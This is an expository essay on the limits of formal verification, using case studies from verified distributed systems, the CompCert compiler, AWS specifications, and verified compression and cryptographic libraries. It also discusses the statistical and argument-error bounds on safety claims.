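# Whether formal models and structural priors escape the unknown-unknowns problem or only relocate it

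## What a guarantee says, and what it leaves out

Safety engineers work to show, before a machine or program goes into service, that it is unlikely to do serious harm. They use two main kinds of evidence. They run the system many times and count the failures, or they model the system and its surroundings and show by proof, calculation or simulation that a given failure cannot occur in the model. The rarer the failures, the more runs it takes to count them. Builders of train controls, flight software and reactor shutdown systems have used proof for decades, and some researchers now want to use it for AI.

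However, a model contains only what people put into it, so no proof about the model can rule out a failure that nobody imagined. This is the unknown-unknowns problem. Some people think formal methods leave less room for surprises, and others think they move the surprises out of the program and into the assumptions. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical-device software whose authors include staff of a verification company, takes both positions. Its abstract describes the dangerous cases as "the ones nobody anticipated" and says formal verification "closes that gap". A few pages later, it says more carefully that the gaps "do not disappear" but move.

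### The basic terms

An *unknown unknown* is a way of failing that nobody has thought of, so it appears in neither the model nor the test set. Donald Rumsfeld made the phrase famous when he was US defence secretary, and *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) opens its outline of safety engineering for learning systems with his remark. The paper mentions that a manhole cover can send a false echo to a car's radar, which would be an unknown unknown for a design team that had never thought of it. Whether the label applies depends on the people and the date, because the same echo is a known problem to anyone who has already encountered it.

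*Formal verification* is mathematical proof that a program meets its *specification*, which states formally what the system must do and what its designers may assume about its surroundings. For the controller of an artificial heart, engineers might prove that a backup takes over whenever the main computer fails. *Worst-case analysis* bounds the most extreme value that a model allows. For the same heart, it could bound how late an alarm can sound, whereas a bench test would give only the slowest alarm so far. A *simulator* is a program that computes how a modelled environment responds to a system's actions. For example, engineers could try out the heart's controller on a software patient and blood pump.

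A *structural prior* is a constraint that designers build into a model before they fit it to data. If they build conservation of energy into a learned model of a free pendulum, the model cannot predict that a pendulum released from rest will swing higher than its starting point.

The *trusted computing base* is everything a proof relies on without proving it. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) gives a typical list for Rust code proven correct in the proof assistant Lean: the Rust compiler, two tools that translate the code into Lean, Lean's small proof-checking kernel, the machine that runs the code, and the specification itself.

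### A guarantee is a conditional

These methods all give a *model-relative guarantee*, which states that if the assumptions hold, the failure cannot happen. This is logically equivalent to saying that if the failure has happened, at least one assumption did not hold. Anyone who accepts the guarantee therefore also accepts that its assumptions list every possible source of the failure.

Jaeger and Hardin (2009) note in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* that even a system with a complete proof of security is open to attack, but that any attack "has to contradict at least one of the hypotheses". They recommend this as a good heuristic for people who want to break formally validated systems.

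Their best example concerns PKCS#11, a standard interface for devices that store secret keys. A device can encrypt and decrypt messages, and it can export a key only in encrypted ("wrapped") form, so that another device can import it. If the model treats encrypted messages and wrapped keys as different types of object, one can prove that no sequence of commands discloses a key. In the real device, both are strings of bytes, and nothing marks which is which. An attacker can export key K wrapped under key W, then ask the device to decrypt the result with W as a message, and the device returns K. The proof was valid, but it relied on the false assumption that nobody would pass a wrapped key to the decrypt command. That assumption was built into the notation, so nobody had to write it down.

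A guarantee may therefore depend on more assumptions than those written down, and it covers only the failure that somebody specified. Jaeger and Hardin describe an airlock whose specification forbids both doors from being open at once. They write it in the B method, a technique for developing software together with its proof. In B, such a rule must hold before and after each operation, but not during it. A malicious programmer can therefore write an "open door 1" operation that also opens door 2, waits, and locks door 2 again before it finishes. Every proof succeeds, but a user who thought the rule applied at all times would be misled.

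The conditional covers cases like this only if we also assume that the specification captures everything its readers would count as a failure. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved, calls the remaining risk "a correct proof of a wrong specification". Rueß and Burton call the distance between intended and specified function a semantic gap, and they expect it wherever a system works in an open context, an environment that nobody can specify completely. Malhotra and colleagues list three places to which the gaps move: "properties nobody thought to state", assumptions about hardware and environment, and the argument that ties a model to the real software. But a property nobody thought to state is still an unknown unknown, so their claim that whatever remains unproven "has a name" is too generous to the method. An engineer can test a named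 assumption about a sensor, but the assumption that nothing has been forgotten doesn't identify anything to test.

Contradictory assumptions are worse, because a contradiction lets you prove anything. Jaeger and Hardin give a specification in B that requires one variable to equal both 0 and 1, and most B tools would report it as 100% proven. Trying to implement the specification exposes the contradiction, though some levels of security certification require a formal specification but no formal implementation.

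### What clean trials can show

Given all this, one might prefer to run the system and count. Suppose a system goes through n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of failure, and never fails. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. How large could p be before a clean record would be a 1-in-20 surprise? Set

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and take logarithms: n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. That is the 95% upper bound. After 10,000 clean trials, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 is still compatible with the record.

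Surgeons have long known the rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged doctors to remember it whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero, and limited it to series of more than 30 patients, where the approximation is good. The exact formula gives nearly the same numbers. With it, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires 29, 299 and 2,995 failure-free trials for bounds of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001. Making the bound ten times smaller takes about ten times as many trials, so a bound of one in a billion would take about three billion.

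The value of a clean record depends on how common the failure would have been. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out for AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a language model. If the two candidate harm rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean record on all 520 prompts is about 14 times less probable under the higher rate, which is respectable evidence for the lower one. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean record is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower, so it hardly helps to choose between them.

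Counting has an advantage over proof because the 3/n bound covers failures of every kind, including kinds nobody foresaw, provided that the failures would have shown up in the trials and somebody would have recognised them.

This bound rests on a model too, because it assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. If the 10,000 trials were 100 scenarios, each run 100 times on a deterministic program, n is really 100 and the bound is 3%. If conditions change after the trials, the bound applies only to the old conditions. Kaur separates three requirements: enough trials, test inputs that represent deployment, and success that carries over beyond the particular inputs tested. More trials help only with the first. Statisticians can estimate probabilities below 3/n by fitting a curve to the worst observed values, but this requires an assumption about the tail.

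Combining proof with random sampling can reduce the number of trials needed. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, describe a safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more. Under the input distribution in their example, smaller inputs make up 99.43% of the total. One call to an automated solver proves the monitor safe on all of these, so random trials are needed only for the remaining 0.57%, where each trial is far more informative than one drawn from the full range. This saving still depends on knowing the input distribution, and a program in use may receive inputs in different proportions.

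### The chance that the argument is wrong

A proof and a calculated risk also share a weakness that has nothing to do with any particular assumption: the people who produced them may have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave this a simple form. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

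The public wants to know P(X), the probability of disaster, but a safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound.

Suppose a report calculates the risk of a disaster as 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The sound-argument term contributes just under 10⁻⁹, and the flawed-argument term contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. A more precise calculation would barely change this total, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A formal proof is the extreme case, since it reduces P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, to zero but leaves the flawed-argument term in place.

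The formula also shows how much a proof can help. Suppose the engineers would have put the risk at 1 in 1,000 without a proof, and would put it there again if the proof turned out to be flawed. If the chance of a flaw is also 1 in 1,000, the proof cuts the risk a thousandfold, to one in a million. To get a 95% bound that low from trials alone, they would need about three million trials without a failure. An argument that might be wrong can therefore still give more assurance than a long record of success, provided the estimated chance of a flaw is roughly right.

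Ord and colleagues collect what figures they can on error rates. One analysis of a large biomedical database estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny of the top ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding and transcription. These are rather loose proxies. A rounding error seldom overturns a conclusion, and none of the figures comes from machine-checked proof, where algebra slips ought to be much rarer. Still, they make it hard to believe in a flaw rate near one in a billion.

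P(X|not A) is harder to estimate. The paper acknowledges that we have very little idea what value to give it, and illustrates the problem with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States. Before RHIC started up, physicists considered whether it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. A 1999 analysis used collisions between cosmic rays in space to bound the risk at less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated bound.

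The safety argument for RHIC did have a flaw. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. By then RHIC had run for five years on the faulty argument. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower, at less than 10⁻¹² per year, so as far as anyone can tell the machine was safe despite the flaw.

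The main safety paper on black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) gave no probability of disaster, so Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, then the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, must stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they saw no substantive argument for so low a figure. They call the numbers illustrative, and conclude that the safety report should not have been the final assessment of the risk.

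In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Johnson (2017) traces how the safety case for the LHC kept changing. In 1999 physicists gave assurances that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, on certain assumptions, the LHC could. A 2003 CERN report argued that any such black holes would evaporate by Hawking radiation, but a year later a pioneer of that theory cast doubt on it. The 2008 paper relied instead on the observed lifetimes of dense stars. Johnson suspects that the defenders were reasoning towards a fixed conclusion. The history also fits a more charitable reading, in which critics found the weak assumptions and the defenders replaced them before the machine ran.

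Risk analysts already distinguish *parameter uncertainty* (which numbers to put into a model) from *model uncertainty* (which model to use). Ord and colleagues find this too crude, because it has no room for plain errors of calculation or for the failure of the background theory. They split the soundness of an argument into three conditions: the theory is adequate (T), the model derived from it is adequate (M), and the calculation is correct (C). Treating C as independent of the others gives

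P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

Their examples show the difference. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric, which was a failure of calculation. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers, who understood the physics, had left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model. Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth as 20 to 40 million years from its loss of heat, before anyone knew of radioactive decay. His was the only one of the three errors that was an unknown unknown for all of science, and choosing his parameters more carefully would not have prevented it.

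Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculated risk is already tiny, extra uncertainty is more likely to raise it than lower it, because almost any other value is higher. They add that independent arguments shrink the possibility of a flaw, even if it never goes away, since all of them would have to fail together. The 2008 LHC paper layers its arguments this way: black holes should decay; if they do not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones; and if that fails too, the survival of dense stars limits how fast they could grow. How independent these layers are is itself a matter of judgement.

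### Eliminated, moved, or hidden

A formal model can affect an unforeseen failure in three ways, whether the system is a web server, a driving rule or a weather forecast.

A guarantee can eliminate a type of failure. Some automatic analysers prove that a program will never divide by zero or read outside an array on any run, without anyone having to imagine the input that would cause the error. Malhotra and colleagues cite the driverless trains of Line 14 of the Paris Métro. The developers used proof in place of unit tests and report no faults since the line opened in October 1998. This is their own report, but it covers a long period.

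A formal guarantee can move the possible failures to fewer places that are easier to check. *Granite* (2026) describes a processor design whose circuits no longer have to be trusted, because a machine-checked proof covers them. The parts that must still be trusted include a contract of about 700 lines that defines the instructions and what they may leak, a model of memory, a model of the outside world and the proof checker. The contract may be wrong, but it is short enough for a person to read.

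A formal guarantee can also move the failure to where nobody looks. Jaeger and Hardin report that when researchers rebuilt the logic of the B method inside another proof assistant, they found that three supposed theorems from the method's standard book did not follow from its rules. The theorems had looked too trivial to check, and toolmakers had built them into automatic provers, where they served as extra axioms "without people knowing it". The researchers found no contradiction, but a false axiom in that position could have undermined any proof that used it.

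An assumption can be known to one person and hidden from another. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) relies on seL4, an operating-system kernel with a correctness proof. The paper lists among its assumptions that the deployed version contains start-up code and device drivers outside the *verification boundary*, the line between code that a proof covers and code that users must trust. Anyone who reads the list knows which code is unverified, but a customer who hears only that the product runs on a verified kernel does not.

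## Verified servers and a verified compiler

Large online services keep copies of their data on several servers so that they can carry on when one crashes. The servers keep the copies in agreement by following a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. The protocol has to work even when messages go missing and machines stop halfway through a task. Programmers find this notoriously hard to get right, which makes the protocol a natural target for proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems whose developers had proven them correct and found 16 bugs, none of them in a proven protocol.

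### Sixteen bugs in three proven systems

The three systems are research prototypes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines each. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single server. Chapar stores values under names and guarantees a weaker property, *causal consistency*, meaning that a client who can see an event's effect can also see its cause.

The proven code cannot send a packet or write to a disk by itself. It relies on a *shim layer*, unproven code that passes its requests to the operating system. The developers assume that the shim behaves in a certain way and prove the protocol correct on that basis.

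Fonseca and colleagues read the source code and documentation, listed the assumptions they found, and tried to break them. They wrote a *fuzzer*, a program that automatically creates awkward conditions. It duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned spurious errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They also spent more than eight months searching for mistakes in the protocols. Eleven of the 16 bugs were in shim layers, three in verification tools and two in specifications.

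One of the simplest bugs was in Verdi. Its clients send requests over TCP, which delivers bytes in order but does not mark where one message ends and the next begins. A server's read returns whatever has arrived so far, which may be only half a request. Verdi's shim treated the result of a single read as a whole request, so when only half had arrived, decoding it raised an error and the server crashed. The remedy is to store the incoming bytes until the request is complete. The proof covered what a server does with complete requests, so it could not expose a mistake in assembling them.

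Chapar's shim made a false assumption about duplicate packets. Fonseca and colleagues built a test with three clients, A, B and C, each connected to a different server:

1. A stores "NA" under the name *key*, then replaces it with "Request".
2. B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name *key-effect*.
3. The network delivers a second copy of the packet that carried "NA". C's server applies it again and overwrites "Request".
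4. C reads *key-effect* and gets "Reply", then reads *key* and gets "NA".

C can see the reply but not the request that caused it, which causal consistency forbids. To prevent this, each update in Chapar carries a record of the earlier updates it depends on, and a server applies it only after applying those. But an old duplicate always passes this check, because the server has already applied everything it depends on. The underlying algorithm was designed for a reliable network, whereas Chapar's servers sent their updates by UDP, which is simpler than TCP but can lose or repeat packets.

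Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency is guaranteed if the communication properties in their formal model hold. So they had written the assumption down, but their shim violated it. Anyone who compared the model with the shim could have found the bug without imagining anything new.

A third bug, also in Chapar, was much closer to an unknown unknown. If a server tried to send a message too large for a UDP packet, the send failed, but a standard library of the OCaml programming language kept the first part of the message in a buffer. That fragment could then join later messages. In one test, this produced a correctly formatted packet whose contents no client had sent, and the other servers stored it. The library's documentation did not mention this behaviour, and OCaml's developers confirmed the problem only after Fonseca and colleagues reported it.

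Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. The Verdi and Chapar proofs were meant to show only that the servers never give wrong answers. A server that stops answering does not contradict them, though this is a serious fault in a system built to stay available.

One of these crashes happened inside code generated from a proven function. When a Verdi server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of memory while using this function to list the missing entries. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not account for memory use. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim bug because the fault lay in the resources available when the program ran. Proven code can therefore still fail in ways that the proof does not cover, so the verification boundary is more than a division between proven and unproven files.

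The tool bugs could have undermined the proofs. IronFleet's build program ran the verifier and stopped if the output reported an error. If the underlying prover crashed, the verifier printed two messages, and the build program read only the first, which reported no errors. The build program then accepted any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet did crash, because its developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. Neither mistake involved the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

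IronFleet's specification did not require servers to execute each request exactly once. A client that receives no answer sends its request again, and a server that executes both copies might add the same amount to a counter twice. IronFleet's code does filter out repeats, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, and they added a comment to the code to make it clear. Before then, users who took "verified" to include exactly-once execution would have had no such warning.

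### What the proofs removed, and how to test the rest

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of confirmed bug reports from four unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. All four had protocol bugs, 12 in total, even though the systems are mature and people have studied such protocols for decades. Finding none in the three verified systems is therefore good evidence that the proofs helped.

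Only about 2% of the 555 bugs in the same sample were in the protocols, while 230 were in the storage of data on individual machines and 160 were in management tools. Proving the protocols of these systems correct would have left nearly all the reported bugs in place, although a protocol bug may do more harm than a typical bug in a management tool. Fonseca and colleagues warn against directly comparing the bug totals of the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified systems have many more features and users, and the bugs were found in different ways.

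They attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component can violate a proven property only if there is a mistake in the code and another in the specification or verifier that hides it. The shim is unverified, so a single mistake there is enough to cause a bug.

The specifications, shims and helper tools that contained the bugs typically total a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted computing base. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a testing toolkit, PK, that concentrates on these parts. It runs Verdi's shim without the verified code and uses a fuzzer to check whether messages and saved records survive intact. It also runs the verifier on programs it should reject, to check that it does.

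To test a specification, PK disables parts of the program at random and tries the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not require the disabled part. For one IronFleet function, PK took an average of 18 attempts to remove the filter for repeated requests without breaking the proof, and for another it took about 8,000.

PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the memory overflow, a verifier that reported success after a user interrupted it, and a faulty check in one of Chapar's client programs. Fonseca and colleagues designed PK after finding these bugs, so the score does not measure what share of new bugs PK would catch.

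They also acknowledge that three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small basis for general claims. They did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier, so the concentration of bugs at the interface partly reflects where they searched. MIT's lecture notes on the paper, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, say only that the proven parts have no bugs "as far as we know".

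Some later verification work openly states that it depends on the interface. In *Igloo*, Sprenger, Klenze and colleagues (2020) present a method for proving distributed systems correct and say that its guarantees assume the real environment, including the input and output libraries, conforms to their model.

### A compiler with a proof

Proofs about programs usually apply to the source code, but the processor runs the instructions that a compiler produces from it. A faulty compiler can therefore break a program whose source code is correct.

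In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the output. If one compiler's output differed from the majority's, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255.

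The compilers they tested included CompCert, which has a proof checked by the proof assistant Coq. The theorem is that if CompCert succeeds in compiling a C program, and the program does nothing that the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array, then the resulting assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. Assembly code is a readable form of the processor's instructions, which a separate program, the assembler, turns into the binary that runs.

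Yang and colleagues found bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, but these were in parts the proof did not cover. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time spent testing, they could no longer find any such errors in the version then under development. In a passage quoted by the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), they called this result "striking" because they had found bugs in the middle stages of translation in every other compiler they tested.

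That clean record applies only to the kind of program Csmith generated. At the time, Csmith could not generate programs with floating-point arithmetic, text strings, recursion or requests for extra memory, so the six years of testing did not cover how CompCert handled them.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) gives the fullest account of what the theorem leaves out. It reviews the known bugs in CompCert and two extended versions, and finds none in the verified parts. Most of the bugs were in the last stage, where unproven code expands CompCert's internal instructions and prints them as assembly code, and a few were in the early stages that read the C program.

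In one extended version, this code printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which computes the opposite. The assembler accepted the result because "and" is also a valid instruction, and the mistake went unnoticed because few programs use "nand". The developers found it by compiling random programs. Another bug, in the code for copying a block of memory, produced wrong programs on four types of processor, again without any error message.

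Monniaux and Boulmé also describe false assumptions that had not yet done any harm. CompCert's model of the processor lists which registers (small internal stores) each operation may overwrite, but the list was incomplete for several operations. CompCert happened to keep nothing important in the missing registers. But a developer could have added a common optimisation that used one of them, proved it correct, and still had a compiler that produced wrong code.

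All the bugs lay outside the proof, which is unsurprising. Monniaux and Boulmé say that CompCert's bugs lie in the trusted computing base "by construction". The small number of bugs is more informative. Monniaux and Boulmé say that many orders of magnitude fewer bugs have been found in CompCert's releases than in ordinary compilers. However, ordinary compilers also have far more users to find bugs.

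Academic researchers have worked hard to eliminate two parts of CompCert's trusted computing base, the logical axioms it uses to connect with unproven code and the step that converts its Coq code into OCaml. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no CompCert bug that came from either. The trusted base also includes the printing code, which nobody had tested systematically and which caused far more trouble.

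CompCert's proof doesn't automatically combine with a proof about the program it compiles. In a remark that Monniaux and Boulmé quote, Gernot Heiser, who led the design of the verified kernel seL4, argued against using CompCert to get an unbroken guarantee from seL4's specification to its assembly code. The two proofs use different logics, and nobody can be certain that they make the same assumptions about the meaning of C. Both proofs could be valid while a mismatch between them let a bug through. Heiser preferred to compile seL4 with GCC and check the translation afterwards.

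Developers are still correcting the unproven parts. The release notes in AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17*, from February 2026, include a fix to the stage that simplifies the program and works out its data types. Monniaux and Boulmé had listed that stage as unverified. In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that the compiler had qualified for use in developing a flight computer for ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. This was the first time developers of critical flight software could count the use of a compiler as certification evidence.

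### Proofs of the wrong statement

In *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), Priya, Zhou and colleagues looked for errors in the specifications of a C library that Amazon Web Services (AWS) builds other software on. AWS had checked the library with CBMC, a tool that searches all executions up to a fixed size for one that violates a stated condition. Priya and colleagues repeated the 169 checks with a different tool. They reported no new bugs in the library but found several errors in its specifications.

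The clearest example concerns a function that multiplies two whole numbers, a and b, and reports an error if the product is too large to store in 64 bits. The specification mistakenly required a + b, rather than a × b, to be too large whenever the function reports an error.

The proof succeeded because the developers had limited a to two values, zero and the largest 64-bit number, as checking every pair of numbers took too long. If a is zero, the product is never too large. If a is the largest number, the product is too large whenever b is 2 or more, but then the sum is too large as well. The wrong statement was therefore true for every input that CBMC considered. When Priya and colleagues removed the limit on a, their tool found a counterexample. One such case is a = b = 2³², where the sum fits in 64 bits but the product is 2⁶⁴, one more than the largest 64-bit number.

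AWS corrected the formula, but the new proof covers none of the code that the library normally runs. Compiling the library for CBMC replaces the multiplication function with CBMC's own overflow test, and the corrected specification uses the same test, so the proof compares that test with itself.

Another error was in the definition of a valid byte buffer, a block of memory with a *capacity* (how much it can hold) and a *length* (how much it holds now). The definition required enough memory for the length instead of the capacity, so an empty buffer with a capacity of 100 bytes and no memory allocated to it counted as valid. Ordinary tests passed because every correct buffer also met this weaker definition, and the mistake remained for at least two years.

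Priya and colleagues found it by changing an assumption. They had first modelled memory requests as always succeeding, an assumption CompCert also makes. When they allowed requests to fail, one of the proofs failed, and the counterexample led them to the definition. Their report prompted AWS to review all its CBMC proofs, and the review uncovered numerous other problems.

In these servers and this compiler, proof confined the known bugs to parts that engineers can identify and that are small enough to test directly. Specifications are among those parts, but they are harder to test than a shim or a printing routine. Engineers can check a shim against the operating system's documented behaviour, but they can often check a specification only against what its author meant.

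## Flaws found in 2026 in verified libraries and proof checkers

Testing the verified servers and CompCert was slow. By 2026, one researcher could leave an AI system to search a verified program for flaws overnight. Such searches, along with some careful reading by people, found flaws in a compression library, a cryptographic library and proof checkers.

### A compression library by AI agents

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a new version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct. They wrote it in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. One of the main theorems is that if you compress any data of less than a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompress it, you get the original data back.

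The theorem applies to files that lean-zip has compressed, not to damaged or malicious files from other sources. It would also hold for a pair of functions that copied their input unchanged, so it needs support from lean-zip's other proofs, which cover parts of the compression format.

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tested the library and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog *To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!*. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to an agent running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, because an agent that knew about the proofs might have given up early.

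The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib. In 105.8 million runs, it found no memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array, in the verified code. It found two bugs outside the verified code.

One flaw was in the Lean runtime, the C++ support code that compiled Lean programs use for tasks such as reserving memory. If a program asked for an array close to the largest size that 64 bits can express, adding a few bytes for the runtime's own records made the total wrap round to a small number. The runtime then reserved a tiny block, and the incoming data ran past its end. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this bug.

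The other bug was in the code that reads ZIP archive headers. It reserved the amount of memory specified in the header without checking that amount against the size of the file. A tiny file whose header specified several exabytes could therefore crash the program. The ordinary unzip program does check the header against the file size.

Nobody had proved anything about the header code, so this bug lay outside the verification boundary, like most of the bugs in the server study and in CompCert. The runtime is part of the trusted computing base of every compiled Lean program, no matter what its author has proved about it.

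In 105.8 million runs, the agent's tools detected no crashes or memory errors in the verified code, but they would have missed a decompressor returning the wrong data without crashing. The agent gave much of the credit to Lean's type system, so a Lean library with no theorems might have done nearly as well. Fuzzers also make new inputs by altering old ones, so the runs were not independent and the 3/n rule does not apply. Still, an attacker would try much the same things, and none of them worked against the verified code.

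### Thirteen vulnerabilities around libcrux

Cryptography suits formal verification because official standards define exactly what the code must compute. The company Cryspen's Rust cryptographic library, libcrux, includes an implementation of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. In *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM*, Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues (2024) described how they proved this implementation free of crashes and functionally correct.

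*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic code. Nine of the vulnerabilities were in unverified code. One of these caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was in a 32-bit counter that supplies a fresh number for each encrypted message. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter returned to zero and the numbers began to repeat, which lets an attacker forge messages when one common cipher is used.

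The other four flaws were in the specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* explains three of them, beginning with a rounding error.

ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3328. To shorten a message, the sender compresses each number to d bits. The receiver expands a compressed number y by calculating 3329y/2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually do this by adding half the divisor, dividing, and dropping the remainder. The correct formula and the one in libcrux's specification were:

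correct: ⌊(3329y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

specification: ⌊(3329y + 1664) / 2^d⌋

The number 1664, half of 3329 rounded down, belongs in the formula for compression, which divides by 3329. With d = 1, the specification expands 0 to 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software slightly exaggerates when it claims that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input at all five values of d it lists. At d = 11, the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0.

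The second error was in the specification of encryption. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials in a transformed form for speed, then converts the product back. The specification left out one of these conversions and added a transformed polynomial to ordinary ones, which gives a meaningless result. In both cases the error was only in the specification, and the Rust code that users run was correct.

The third error was a false lemma. It stated that a function for reading 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, returns only 0 or 1. A developer had copied the lemma from the 1-bit version of the function and left the bound unchanged.

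The fourth concerned ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. According to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs' libcrux* (2026), libcrux specified a multiplication incorrectly, and the proofs for a fast version of the code on Intel processors relied on that specification as an axiom.

Running the proofs in full should have exposed the first three errors, because you cannot prove that correct code matches a wrong formula, or that every 12-bit number is 0 or 1. But the build system *admitted* the relevant modules, meaning it accepted their proofs without checking them. For the false lemma, this was the default setting for modules that took a long time to check, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned checking on. Cryspen's public status table still listed the correctness of these modules as proven. Only a test or a careful reader could have caught the ML-DSA error,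 because it was in an axiom, which a checker accepts without proof.

Symbolic Software argues that even complete proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definitions. That can't be right for the two ML-KEM specifications, because the code was correct and so couldn't have been proved to match a wrong specification. Fonseca and colleagues credited this redundancy between code and specification for the bug-free protocols, but it offers no protection if nobody runs the proofs.

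Cryspen had stated its position shortly before the four claims appeared. On 12 February, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that several bugs had recently been found in libcrux but none in its verified code, and that he would be very interested to hear of any there. He stressed that much of the library was still unverified and that the repository documented which parts had proofs. He also wrote that all the code must pass verification again before any change is accepted, which is hard to reconcile with the build settings that Symbolic Software describes.

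His evidence from HACL*, an older verified library used in Firefox and Linux, is more reassuring. Its developers generate about 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source and add about 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years they twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C, which makes up just over 1% of the code.

It is unclear whether Cryspen has publicly answered the four claims about its specifications and proofs. Its later security notices concern other problems. For example, GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* page describes a fault in running code, where a signature checker accepted values above the permitted maximum. *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, which sides firmly with Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

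Both firms have something to sell, and they had already quarrelled over earlier bug reports. But the code is public, and anyone can check the rounding error by hand. The two wrong ML-KEM specifications did no known harm to users because the running code was correct, but people who relied on the status table were trusting proofs that nobody had checked.

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library. He found the same types of failure in both, but the projects differed greatly in how they document the verification boundary, whether they run their proofs automatically, and how clearly they explain what the proofs cover.

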